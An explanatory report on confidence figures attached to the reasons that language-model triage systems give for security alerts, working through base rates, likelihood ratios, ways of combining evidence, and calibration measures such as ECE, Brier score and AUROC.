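# Confidence Figures on the Reasons in AI Security Alerts: Calibration and Use by Analysts

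## Security alerts, triage and escalation records with confidence figures

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems and handles security alerts. According to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), 79% of SOCs use some kind of AI tool, though only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Some SOCs now have a language model read the alerts before a person does. The model's output includes a judgement on whether the alert looks like an attack, the reasons for it, and a confidence figure between 0 and 1. Usually one figure covers the whole answer. Some systems also give a figure for each reason, but what that figure means and how an analyst should use it are much less settled.

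### From logs to triage

Security monitoring starts with logs, the records that computers keep of logins, network connections, programs and files. David S describes the usual arrangement in *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects the logs, correlates them, checks them against rules and produces alerts for analysts to triage.

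An alert is a record that a detection rule or model creates when it finds activity that may be an attack. It typically includes the time, the name of the rule, and the accounts, machines or network addresses involved. Triage is the first decision about an alert, whether to close it or pass it on for investigation. In larger security operations centers, the most junior analysts (tier 1) triage alerts, and tiers 2 and 3 investigate them.

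*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, draws on the work of researchers on the project as entry-level analysts in a university SOC. An analyst there claims an alert from the queue, reads its details, looks up addresses and domains in several unconnected tools, writes down the findings, and then closes the alert or hands it to tier 2. The researchers handled eight real tickets by hand, taking 9 to 18 minutes on each and 13 on average. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), of the security company CrowdStrike, put the time much higher in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, at about an hour per "detection", their word for an alert.

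### Why most alerts are benign

Detection rules tend to be broad because narrow rules miss attacks, but broad rules also match a lot of ordinary work. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted the alerts at the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day, for a team of nine. Only 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attack attempts. Another 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched its intended pattern but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For instance, a rule may correctly flag a machine with a vulnerable version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system depends on it.

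Analysts often call such alerts false positives, although the rule fired correctly. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners, who confirmed that false positives are very common. The practitioners they interviewed widely attributed most false positives to benign triggers. An automatic triage system may find nothing in the alert itself that shows it to be harmless, because the explanation lies in somebody's travel plans or in a maintenance job that a colleague approved last week.

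The Illinois figures come from one SOC with an unusually open research network and exclude alerts from monitoring software on individual machines, so the share of real attacks will differ elsewhere. The share also depends on whether failed attempts count as malicious. If they do, the malicious share rises from one alert in ten thousand to more than a quarter. The same choice determines whether a model that labels a failed attempt "malicious" is correct.

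### The two errors and their costs

An analyst who receives a harmless alert loses a few minutes or an hour. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) that a closed alert may receive no further review, so an attack behind it can continue unnoticed.

The loss is not always total, since one attack tends to set off several alerts. A single compromised database server at the Illinois centre produced more than a thousand. But the extra alerts are not always enough. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) ran Google's Gemini 4 as the triage step in a simulated company network, where it closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack. Of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected, 12 were left with no alert.

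Leaving an alert unopened has much the same effect as closing it. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a survey in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day, seven people to manage them, and an investigation rate of 37%. At that rate, each person would investigate about 230 alerts a day, which would take 38 hours at ten minutes each, so "investigated" must often mean a glance or an automatic check. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) summarises another survey, in which 60% of 250 security professionals said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a material incident. Vendors with an interest in the results paid for both surveys.

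Fewer escalations usually mean more missed attacks. Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising a model's investigation on the same 1,247 alerts. The method that sent the fewest alerts to analysts (8.5%) closed 54% of the alerts that came from attacks.

Unequal costs translate into a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is an attack. Closing the alert costs, on average, *p* times the cost of a miss, while escalating it costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalation is therefore the cheaper choice once *p* exceeds

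cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, calculates that if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for investigating an alert is *p* = 1/11, or about 0.09. A SOC that weighs the two errors this way should look at an alert even when the odds are nearly ten to one that it is harmless. This assumes that *p* is a real probability, which a number written by a model may not be.

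### What the model receives and returns

In the simplest arrangement, the model answers in one step. Canale's model, for example, receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and some context about the people and devices involved.

Other systems let the model search the logs first. In an example from Banstola and colleagues, the agent investigated an alert about a connection to a suspicious server. It retrieved the connection's network logs and looked up the domain in VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many antivirus engines. It then traced the internal address to a device and the device to its owner, and wrote its report. With the agent's help, the eight tickets took the researchers about eight and a half minutes on average. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), the model plans its own database queries and keyword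 searches, and can request one more round if the results are inconclusive.

What comes back is an escalation record, the structured output that carries the model's verdict, its reasons and any confidence figures to an analyst. The verdict is the overall answer, such as malicious or benign. The usual fields are these, and Canale's model returns all of them except the summary:

- a verdict
- one confidence from 0 to 1
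- the identifiers of the events the model relied on
- a short summary

Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a commercial agent that returns a true-positive or false-positive verdict, a confidence level for that verdict and an explanation. Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage* describes a commercial product that lists each finding behind a verdict separately, with its evidence. The Stellar Cyber documentation does not describe a confidence figure for individual findings.

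Per-reason confidence, a separate figure for each reason, is rarer. A sample output from Eilertsen and colleagues comes close. It gives a verdict of malicious at 0.9, then lists two behaviours, each with its own figure and a one-sentence justification. Password guessing is listed at 0.9, based on 286 failed logins for one user, and scanning of the web server at 0.7. Their sample output from an earlier step of the workflow lists the scanning at 0.5 with an identical justification, which does not explain the difference.

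### An escalation record with a figure on each reason

In this invented case, an employee's account logs in from an unknown device in a new country, then downloads an unusual volume of files. A rule raises an alert, and the model searches the account's history and returns this record.

| Field | Content | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Malicious | 0.85 |
| Events relied on | login-0412, device-0413, files-0431 | |
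| Summary | Probable takeover of the account, followed by theft of files | |
| Reason 1 | The account has never used this device before | 0.9 |
| Reason 2 | The account has never logged in from this country before | 0.8 |
| Reason 3 | The volume of downloads is far above the employee's usual level | 0.7 |

All three reasons would also fit an employee who is travelling with a new laptop and wants the files for the flight home, and the logs may well look the same either way.

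### What the figures are for

The most consequential use of confidence figures is to trigger automatic action at a threshold. Canale's system closes an alert when the model labels it "benign" with a confidence of 0.7 or more, and a stricter variant requires 0.9. If those figures were true probabilities, closing an alert at 0.7 would mean accepting a 30% chance of an attack. By the cost formula, that makes sense only if a miss costs no more than about 2.3 times as much as a false alarm. At 0.9, the limit rises to nine times as much.

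In an example from Google's *Triage and respond to cases*, a high-confidence true-positive verdict triggers a scripted response that disconnects a computer from the network. Some set-ups require a person to approve the response first.

CrowdStrike's analysts told Khanna and colleagues that they would be comfortable with automatic closing if 98% of the closed detections were in fact benign, and with moving detections to the front of the queue if 99% of those were malicious. At an hour per detection, automatically closing 100 detections at the 98% standard would save about 100 hours of work but miss two malicious detections.

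Ordering the queue is less demanding than applying a threshold, because it depends only on how the figures rank. If the model halved every figure, a threshold of 0.7 would stop working, but the queue order would not change.

A figure on the verdict is enough for both of these purposes. Figures on the reasons serve a different purpose, helping the analyst decide which reason to check first. In the example, the download volume has the lowest figure, 0.7, so the analyst would start with the employee's file history. Starting with the least certain reason may not be best, because a phone call to ask whether the employee is abroad could settle the verdict sooner.

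### Stated and computed confidence

Every figure in the example is a stated confidence, meaning that the model writes it as part of its answer. Computed confidence comes from outside the model's text. One method takes the probability that the model gave to the word "malicious", as against "benign", when it wrote the verdict. Another runs the same alert several times and counts the verdicts, so eight malicious verdicts in ten runs give 0.8. A third trains a second model to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and to estimate whether the verdict is right. Khanna and colleagues used this third method. Their triage model reasons in writing before it answers, and that reasoning has already settled the verdict by the time the model writes it, so the probability of the verdict word is close to 1 whether the verdict is right or wrong.

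Fine-tuning can also lead a model to state the same confidence for every answer. The models that Canale fine-tuned for triage always stated 0.9 because every example in their training data carried that figure, so a threshold at 0.9 could not be used to separate their answers. Canale suggests computing the confidence outside the text instead, but did not test this.

Confidence is harder to compute for a single reason than for a verdict. The verdict is one of two or three possible words, while a reason is a sentence that the model can phrase in many ways and may leave out of some runs. The figures analysts see on reasons are therefore likely to be stated by the model rather than computed. Judging these stated figures requires evidence on three questions. Does the 0.9 on the unknown device mean that the device really is new to the account, or that a new device points to an attack? Are the reasons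 a model marks 0.8 right about eight times in ten? Do analysts make better decisions when they see the figures?

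## What a confidence figure on one reason can mean, and how reasons combine

In the example record, the statement that the account has never used this device before carries a confidence of 0.9. Nothing in the record defines that figure, and the question "how confident are you in this reason?" has more than one correct answer. On assumptions set out below, the answers for the unknown device are:

| Question | Answer |
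|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | Probability 0.99 |
| Is this an attack, judging by this fact alone? | Probability 0.17 |
| How much more common is this fact in attacks than in harmless alerts? | 20 times |

The statement that the device is new is almost certainly true, because the login history shows which devices the account has used. The remaining 1% allows for gaps in the logs, or for a familiar laptop that has a new identifier after a reinstallation. But most people who log in from a new device have just bought one, so an attack is still unlikely on this fact alone. The 20 is a likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the fact as evidence and, unlike a probability, can be far above 1. An analyst who took the 0.99 for the probability of an attack would overestimate that probability almost sixfold.

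A model may list a fact that is true and strong evidence but had no effect on its verdict, for instance because the download volume had already determined the verdict. A tester can check this by removing the fact from the input, running the model again and comparing the verdicts. Asking the model is less reliable, because its written reasoning may not reflect its internal confidence.

Early expert systems had the same problem. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 2014; written in 1985) distinguishes absolute belief, which is how probable a hypothesis is now, from change in belief, which is how far a piece of evidence moved that belief. MYCIN, a medical system for diagnosing infections, attached a "certainty factor" to each of its rules. Its designers meant a change in belief, but the project ended up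 asking experts for absolute beliefs and combining the answers as if they were changes. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013; also written in 1985) attributes this partly to vague questions such as "How strongly does E confirm H?"

Prompts for alert triage can give the figure yet another meaning. Tsegai and colleagues print one that instructs the model to match its confidence in the verdict to the quality of the evidence, using 0.8 and above only for verdicts that the evidence directly supports and 0.5 to 0.7 where the evidence is thin. The figure is then a grade for the evidence, so verdicts given 0.8 could be right 95% of the time, or 60%, even if the model followed its instructions.

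### Likelihood ratios and the base rate

Suppose that 1% of alerts are attacks, and that the three facts in the example occur at the following (invented) rates.

| Fact | Share of attacks with it | Share of harmless alerts with it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack from this fact alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown device | 60% | 3% | 20 | 0.17 |
| New country | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0.09 |
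| Unusual download volume | 40% | 8% | 5 | 0.05 |

Out of 10,000 alerts, 100 are attacks and 9,900 are harmless. An unknown device appears in 60 of the attacks and 297 of the harmless alerts, so 60 of the 357 alerts (17%) with an unknown device are attacks.

Bayes' rule gives the same result more quickly in odds, the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

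A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or 0.17.

A weighted average accounts for doubt about the fact itself, under conditions that Heckerman sets out. The probability of an attack is 0.17 if the device is new and about 0.004 if it is not. The average is still 0.17 with 0.99 certainty that the device is new, but it falls to 0.09 with 0.5 certainty. Whether the statement is true therefore matters, but in a case like this one the logs leave so little doubt that a confidence figure for it adds almost nothing.

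The base rate has a much larger effect. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

Axelsson then applies the argument to a small computer site that produces a million log records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Missing some intrusions makes far less difference. At the lower false alarm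 rate, 58% of alarms would still be real if the detector caught 70% of intrusions, compared with 66% if it caught them all. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system.

He acknowledges that his frequencies are assumptions, but his argument requires only that attacks are rare. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly points out that a user who sets off a good detector may be no more likely to be a hacker than to be a normal user.

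Axelsson's calculation gives the share of real attacks among a detector's alarms, and that share is the base rate for the analyst or model reading the alerts. At the Illinois centre's base rate of 0.01%, three independent reasons with a combined likelihood ratio of 1000 would give a probability of attack of only 0.09. If failed attempts count as attacks, the base rate is higher and the same reasons would give more than 0.99. Without the base rate, a model can estimate how strongly a fact indicates an attack, but it has no sound way to convert that into a probability. However, likelihood ratios also differ between organisations, so a login from a new country is weak evidence of an attack at a firm of travelling consultants.

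The base rate can also already reflect some of the evidence. If the detection rule fires only on logins from new countries, every alert from it has that feature, so the 1% attack rate among those alerts already accounts for it. Adding the new country as a reason would count it twice. Without the new country, the other two facts in the example would give a probability of 0.50.

### Combining independent reasons

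When the reasons are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. In the example, 20 × 10 × 5 = 1000, so the odds of an attack rise from 1:99 to 1000:99, which is a probability of 0.91.

Independence here means that within each group, attacks and harmless alerts, one fact doesn't make another more or less likely. In that case, 12 of the 100 attacks in 10,000 alerts show all three facts (60% × 50% × 40%), but only about one of the 9,900 harmless alerts does (3% × 5% × 8%). Three facts together can therefore make an attack very likely even if each alone leaves it unlikely, because harmless alerts hardly ever show all three.

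### When two reasons share a cause

Now suppose the company gives employees a new laptop for business trips. An unknown device still appears in 3% of harmless alerts and a new country in 5%, but the two tend to appear together. Among harmless alerts with an unknown device, half also have a new country, the same proportion as among attacks. Once the analyst knows about the device, the new country adds no further evidence of an attack, so the pair has a likelihood ratio of 20 instead of 200.

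Multiplying by 5 for the download volume gives 20 × 5 = 100, so the odds are 100 to 99 and the probability is 0.50. In the 10,000 alerts, all three facts still appear in 12 attacks, but now also in about 12 harmless alerts. The figures for the single reasons are still 0.17 for the unknown device, 0.09 for the new country and 0.05 for the download volume. From these figures alone, an analyst could not tell whether the combined probability was 0.91 or 0.50.

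In *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, Henrion (2013, written in 1987) treats such a failure of independence as a sign that the model lacks a variable. He was building a system to diagnose root damage in apple trees. His expert first linked cold damage in the orchard and reports of cold damage in the region directly to the weather records, then realised that the two were also related in another way. Adding a variable for whether the region had actually suffered cold damage solved the problem. In the alert, the missing variable is whether the employee is travelling, and asking about that directly is better than guessing how much the device and country reasons overlap.

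Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, use a simpler safeguard in a forecasting system. A language model gives each piece of evidence a key that identifies its source, and the system keeps only one item per source. This works when several news articles quote one report. In the business trip example, it would probably keep both reasons, because the device and the country can come from different logs. They share an explanation, so a key for triage would have to identify that explanation.

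Intrusion detection offers some evidence that these details matter. In *Bayesian Event Classification for Intrusion Detection*, Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues used four models to score the arguments that programs pass to the operating system, based on features such as string length and the mix of characters. The usual method was to add up the scores and raise an alarm if the total passed a threshold. They replaced the sum with a Bayesian network that included two dependencies between the models and a separate confidence for each model's output. When both methods were set to catch every attack, the network raised half as many false alarms.

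The false alarms that disappeared came from short strings, which have too few characters to judge the mix reliably. The gain therefore came mainly from recognising when one score deserved little weight, and less from removing double counting. The test covered only attacks on four programs in a simulated data set from 1999, but it supports keeping two numbers separate, one for how suspicious a feature looks and one for how far to trust that assessment.

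### Reasons for a benign explanation

A fact that is more common in harmless alerts than in attacks has a likelihood ratio below 1. Suppose the company's travel system shows a booking for the country in question, and that among alerts with the three facts above, such a booking is 20 times as common in harmless alerts as in attacks. Its likelihood ratio is then 1/20, so in the business-trip case it lowers the odds of an attack from 100:99 to 5:99, and the probability from 0.50 to 0.05.

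Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, in which reasons for an attack are positive and reasons for a benign explanation negative. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed this measure in 1878 and called it the weight of evidence. In logarithms to base 10, the sum for the business trip is:

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Base rate of 1% | −2.0 |
| Unknown device | +1.3 |
| New country, once the device is known | 0 |
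| Unusual download volume | +0.7 |
| Travel booking | −1.3 |
| Total | −1.3 |

A total of 0 would mean even odds, and −1.3 means odds of about 1 to 20.

The sum should also include checks that found nothing suspicious. If the model had checked the device and found it familiar, that would have been evidence against an attack, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.4, because the device is familiar in 40% of attacks and 97% of harmless alerts. A record that lists only suspicious findings makes the case for an attack look stronger than it is. The record also has to state whether each reason counts for or against an attack. A confidence of 0.9 on "the employee passed the usual second login check" could mean the model is 90% sure that the check took place, that the alert is harmless, or that there is an attack despite the check.

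### Why averaging and noisy-OR give the wrong answer

The three single-reason probabilities in the example are 0.17, 0.09 and 0.05. Different ways of combining them give very different results.

| Method | Probability of attack |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.10 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.28 |
| Bayes' rule, with device and country sharing a cause | 0.50 |
| Bayes' rule, with independent reasons | 0.91 |

An average can never exceed the highest figure that goes into it. The average is 0.17 with only the unknown device, falls to 0.13 when the new country is added, and falls to 0.10 when the download volume is added, although each fact makes an attack more likely. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* describes a similar case in medicine, in which one doctor reads a patient's scan and another reads the blood test. Both find the patient probably healthy, and averaging their probabilities ignores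 that they used different information. Averaging makes more sense for several estimates based on the same evidence, such as repeated runs of a model on one alert, where the aim is to reduce random variation.

Noisy-OR is a rule for combining causes. It starts with a risk *r* of zero and updates it for each new item with weight *w*:

*r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

In the example, *r* goes from 0 to 0.17, then to 0.24 and 0.28. Henrion gives two conditions for using the rule. Each cause must have some probability of being enough to produce the effect by itself, and whether one cause is enough must not depend on which others are present. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) argues that the rule suits medicine because a disease can normally produce its symptoms without another disease.

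Henrion's orchard also includes a case where the noisy-OR rule worked. Late pruning, late fertilising and a warm autumn can each make an apple tree grow late in the season. The expert had estimated the probability of late growth for all eight combinations of these causes, and noisy-OR approximately reproduced those estimates using only four of them.

In the alert, cause and effect are reversed, because the attack or the business trip produces the login from an unknown device. The figure of 0.28 would be the probability that at least one of three unrelated accounts was under attack if each account showed one of the three facts. For a single account that shows all three, it is far too low, because each of the three probabilities already includes the low base rate, which should count only once. Henrion's version of the rule, which allows for a base rate, gives 0.27, so it does not correct the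 problem.

Noisy-OR also cannot represent reasons to think an alert is benign, because a weight between 0 and 1 can only raise the risk or leave it unchanged. *An intercausal cancellation model for Bayesian-network engineering* (Woudenberg, Van Der Gaag and Rademaker) reports that careless use of the rule can substantially worsen a model's results, especially where some causes cancel the effects of others.

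The formula can still be useful with different weights. MYCIN combined positive certainty factors this way, and Heckerman shows that the method agrees with Bayes' rule for independent evidence if the weights come from likelihood ratios. Each weight should be 1 − 1/(likelihood ratio), which gives 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 for the three facts. These combine to 0.999, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1000. After applying the base rate, the probability of an attack is 0.91, not 0.999. Security tools may also use noisy-OR without a strict probabilistic meaning. Canale's pipeline, for example, uses it to score risk and gives lower weights to signals from rules that fire often.

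### How language models combine evidence

A language model that writes a verdict after reading all the evidence may not follow any of these rules. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how nine models change their answers to arithmetic problems when a user or a tool proposes a different one. Bayes' rule gives a model's original beliefs a weight of 1 on a logarithmic scale and adds the new evidence to them. The actual weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models. Arithmetic problems are very different from security alerts, but similar underweighting in triage would have serious consequences. A model that gave the 1% base rate half its proper weight would calculate a combined probability of 0.99 from the three independent reasons, instead of 0.91.

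One remedy is to have the model rate each piece of evidence separately and then combine the ratings with a formula. In Chen and colleagues' system, the model is given one item at a time and rates how strongly that item supports each possible outcome. Fixed rules convert the ratings into likelihoods, and Bayes' rule combines these with a base rate. The system estimates the base rate separately, from past data or with a model that is not given the evidence. This method improved most measures of accuracy and calibration over a single prompt containing all the evidence.

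The system can also measure how much each reason contributes by leaving it out and recalculating. Removing the new country lowers the probability from 0.91 to 0.50 in the example with independent reasons, but changes nothing in the business-trip case. This calculation is exact when the formula produces the verdict. When a model writes its own verdict, the only way to tell whether a fact mattered is to run the model again without it.

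Murphy (2026) got the opposite result on accuracy in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. His forecasting agent searches the web and revises its probability and a summary of the evidence after each step. It was more accurate than a version that asked the model for likelihoods and applied Bayes' rule explicitly. But Chen and colleagues compared the formula with a single prompt, while Murphy compared it with an agent that updates as it goes. Both used forecasting questions, so neither shows which method would be more accurate on alerts. The formula's clearer advantage is that an analyst can see how each reason changed the probability.

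### What makes a figure on a reason testable

The figures in the example record were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the reasons and 0.85 for the verdict. Their implications depend on the definition:

- **The statement is true.** If errors are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one of the three statements is false.
- **This is an attack, judging by this fact alone.** The unknown device would already give 0.9. The verdict is only 0.85, so the other two facts taken together would have to count against an attack, although the record presents them as reasons for one.
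- **This would be an attack if attacks and harmless alerts were equally common to begin with.** Heckerman suggests this form of question because the answer converts directly into a likelihood ratio. The ratios would be 9, 4 and 2.3. With independent reasons and a base rate of 1%, the verdict should be 0.46. A verdict of 0.85 would require a base rate of about 6%.

All three are possible meanings, and only the prompt or the schema (the specification of the record's fields) can say which one applies. It has to state the event that the figure refers to, in a form that someone can later mark as true or false. If that event is an attack, it also has to state the base rate, which other facts the model should take as known, and whether a failed attempt counts as an attack. For the unknown device, a testable entry might look like this:

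| Field | Content | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | device-0413 is absent from this account's logins over the past 12 months | Search the logs |
| Probability that the statement is true | 0.99 | Compare with the share of such statements that the logs confirm |
| Share of attacks with this fact | 0.60 | Count among confirmed attacks |
| Share of harmless alerts with this fact | 0.03 | Count among confirmed harmless alerts |
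| Possible shared explanation | Business trip; also covers the new country | Count how often the two facts occur together in harmless alerts |

*BASIL* (2025) shows how to check a model's figures against one another before any outcomes are known. It prompts the model separately for the probability of an outcome without the evidence, its probability given the evidence, and the probability of the evidence if the outcome is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule then shows whether the answers are consistent. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, since the model may have the wrong base rate.

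Some of these tests are much easier than others. An analyst can confirm a statement from the logs within minutes. The share of attacks with an unknown device is harder to measure, because at a base rate of 1% it takes 10,000 alerts to collect 100 attacks, and an attack behind a wrongly closed alert may never be counted. A SOC would find the overlap caused by business trips among the harmless alerts, which are plentiful. In 9,900 harmless alerts, an unknown device and a new country would occur together about 15 times if they were independent, and about 150 times if business trips linked them as described.

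The verdict can be badly calibrated even if every figure on the reasons passes its test. In the business-trip case, 17% of alerts with an unknown device are attacks, as are 9% of those with a new country and 5% of those with an unusual download volume, as the figures state. A system that multiplied the three likelihood ratios would report 0.91 whenever all three facts appeared, but only half of those alerts would be attacks. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) shows that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated, so averaging does not avoid the problem. Figures for the truth of the statements are even less informative about the verdict, because every statement about a travelling employee can be correct while the alert is harmless. The verdict's own figure has to be compared with how often the alerts turned out to be attacks.

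## How to measure whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

To compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, a tester needs the confidence the model stated for each answer and a label marking that answer right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that most benchmarks already provide both. Yet none of the nine recent model releases they reviewed, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, came with calibration results. In a SOC, the calculation is simple, but good labels are scarce, especially for the reasons given in alerts.

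### Calibration and the expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the verdicts it gives with 0.9 confidence are right. If only seven out of ten such verdicts are right, the calibration gap is 0.2 and the model is overconfident.

The expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to a model that states many different figures. It sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps, with more weight for larger groups:

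ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Here are 100 invented verdicts with three different figures.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.08. A reliability diagram plots the same groups as points, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the 0.9 group lies below it, which indicates overconfidence, and the 0.5 group lies above it, which indicates underconfidence.

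The ECE is rarely zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. It ignores the direction of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so chance deviations add up. If a calibrated model states 0.9, its accuracy on a group of ten answers will differ from 0.9 by 0.07 on average, and on a group of 100 by 0.02. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) propose an estimate that does not group answers. They fit a correction to the confidence figures on part of the data and measure how much it improves the figures on the rest. On average, this estimate does not exceed the true error.

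The choice of groups also matters because models use few different figures. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 in their answers to multiple-choice and mathematics questions. Each model's three most common figures covered 78% to 92% of its answers, and about 90% or more of the figures given were multiples of five. With so many answers at 90, 95 or 100, a small shift in a group's boundary can move a large share of them and change the ECE. Grouping by the exact figure avoids this problem and is practical when a model uses only 15 to 28 different figures, as these did.

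### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If a model gives ten verdicts at 0.9 confidence and seven are right, each right verdict adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, for a total of 2.5 and an average of 0.25. A model that stated 0.5 every time would also score 0.25, however many of its verdicts were right. Stating 0.7 for all ten verdicts would have scored 0.21.

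The 100 verdicts in the table have a Brier score of 0.19. If the model had stated the share of verdicts that were right in each group (0.8, 0.7 and 0.7), the score would have been 0.18. Miscalibration accounts for the 0.01 difference, and the remaining 0.18 comes from the mix of right and wrong verdicts within each group. Stating the overall accuracy of 0.76 for every verdict would also have scored 0.18, slightly better than the model's three different figures.

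A Brier score means little without a baseline for comparison, especially when attacks are rare. If 1% of alerts are attacks, a program that gives every alert a 0.01 probability of attack without reading it scores 0.0099, which looks excellent.

### Discrimination and AUROC

A model that states 0.9 confidence for every verdict and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes for any constant figure equal to overall accuracy. But an analyst cannot use the figure to decide which verdicts to check first, because it is the same for all of them.

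Sorting depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

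For example, a model might assign confidence figures of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to three right verdicts, and 0.7 and 0.5 to two wrong ones. Of the six pairs of one right and one wrong verdict, five have the higher figure on the right verdict, so the AUROC is 0.83. The 100 verdicts in the table have an AUROC of only 0.57, although their ECE of 0.08 may look respectable. The AUROC depends only on how the figures rank, as does the order of a queue sorted by them.

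Studies of triage use AUROC to measure either how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, as here, or how well a score separates attacks from harmless alerts. A model can do well on the second measure even if its confidence doesn't indicate which of its verdicts are likely to be wrong.

AUROC for reasons can be computed by comparing all the reasons in a test set or only those in the same alert. A model might give high figures to every reason in an easy alert and low figures to every reason in a hard one. Its AUROC over all reasons could then be high even if the order within each alert was random. An analyst deciding which reason to check first in an alert needs the order within that alert to be right.

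### Pooled results can hide errors

Suppose a model gives 950 benign verdicts and 50 malicious ones, all at 0.95.

| Verdict | Number | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Malicious | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Overall accuracy is exactly 95%, which matches the stated confidence, so the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But the model is underconfident in its benign verdicts and far too confident in its malicious ones. The 1,000 alerts include 38 attacks, and the model classified half of them as benign.

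Pooling different types of reasons can hide miscalibration. If a model assigns 0.9 confidence to 300 facts from the logs, of which 297 are right, and to 100 inferences about the attacker's aim, of which 63 are right, then 360 of 400 are right overall. This matches the stated confidence, even though the model is underconfident about the facts (99% right) and overconfident about the inferences (63% right). A tester should therefore report results separately for each verdict, detection rule and type of reason.

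Some groups of inputs with different calibration errors are harder to identify in advance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a method that learns which inputs have similar calibration errors and averages the errors among neighbours. In artificial data with three hidden groups, its estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true errors, although the pooled reliability diagram looked almost perfect. They then tested twelve language models on four benchmarks and found calibration differences between groups of inputs in many cases, but not for every model and data set. These tests concerned confidence in whole answers, not in single reasons.

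### The threshold for closing an alert

ECE weights all gaps equally, but a SOC that closes alerts automatically cares mainly about errors near its threshold. The earlier escalation formula counted only reviews of harmless alerts as a cost. If reviews of real attacks count too, closing an alert is cheaper only when the probability of an attack is below the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. The two formulas give almost the same threshold when a miss costs far more than a review.

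If a missed attack is as bad as 200 reviews, the threshold is 0.005, and a benign verdict needs a confidence above 99.5%. Models tend to write round figures, and one that answers in whole percentages can exceed 99.5% only by stating 100%. In Dai and Wang's tests on general questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions for which it stated 100%.

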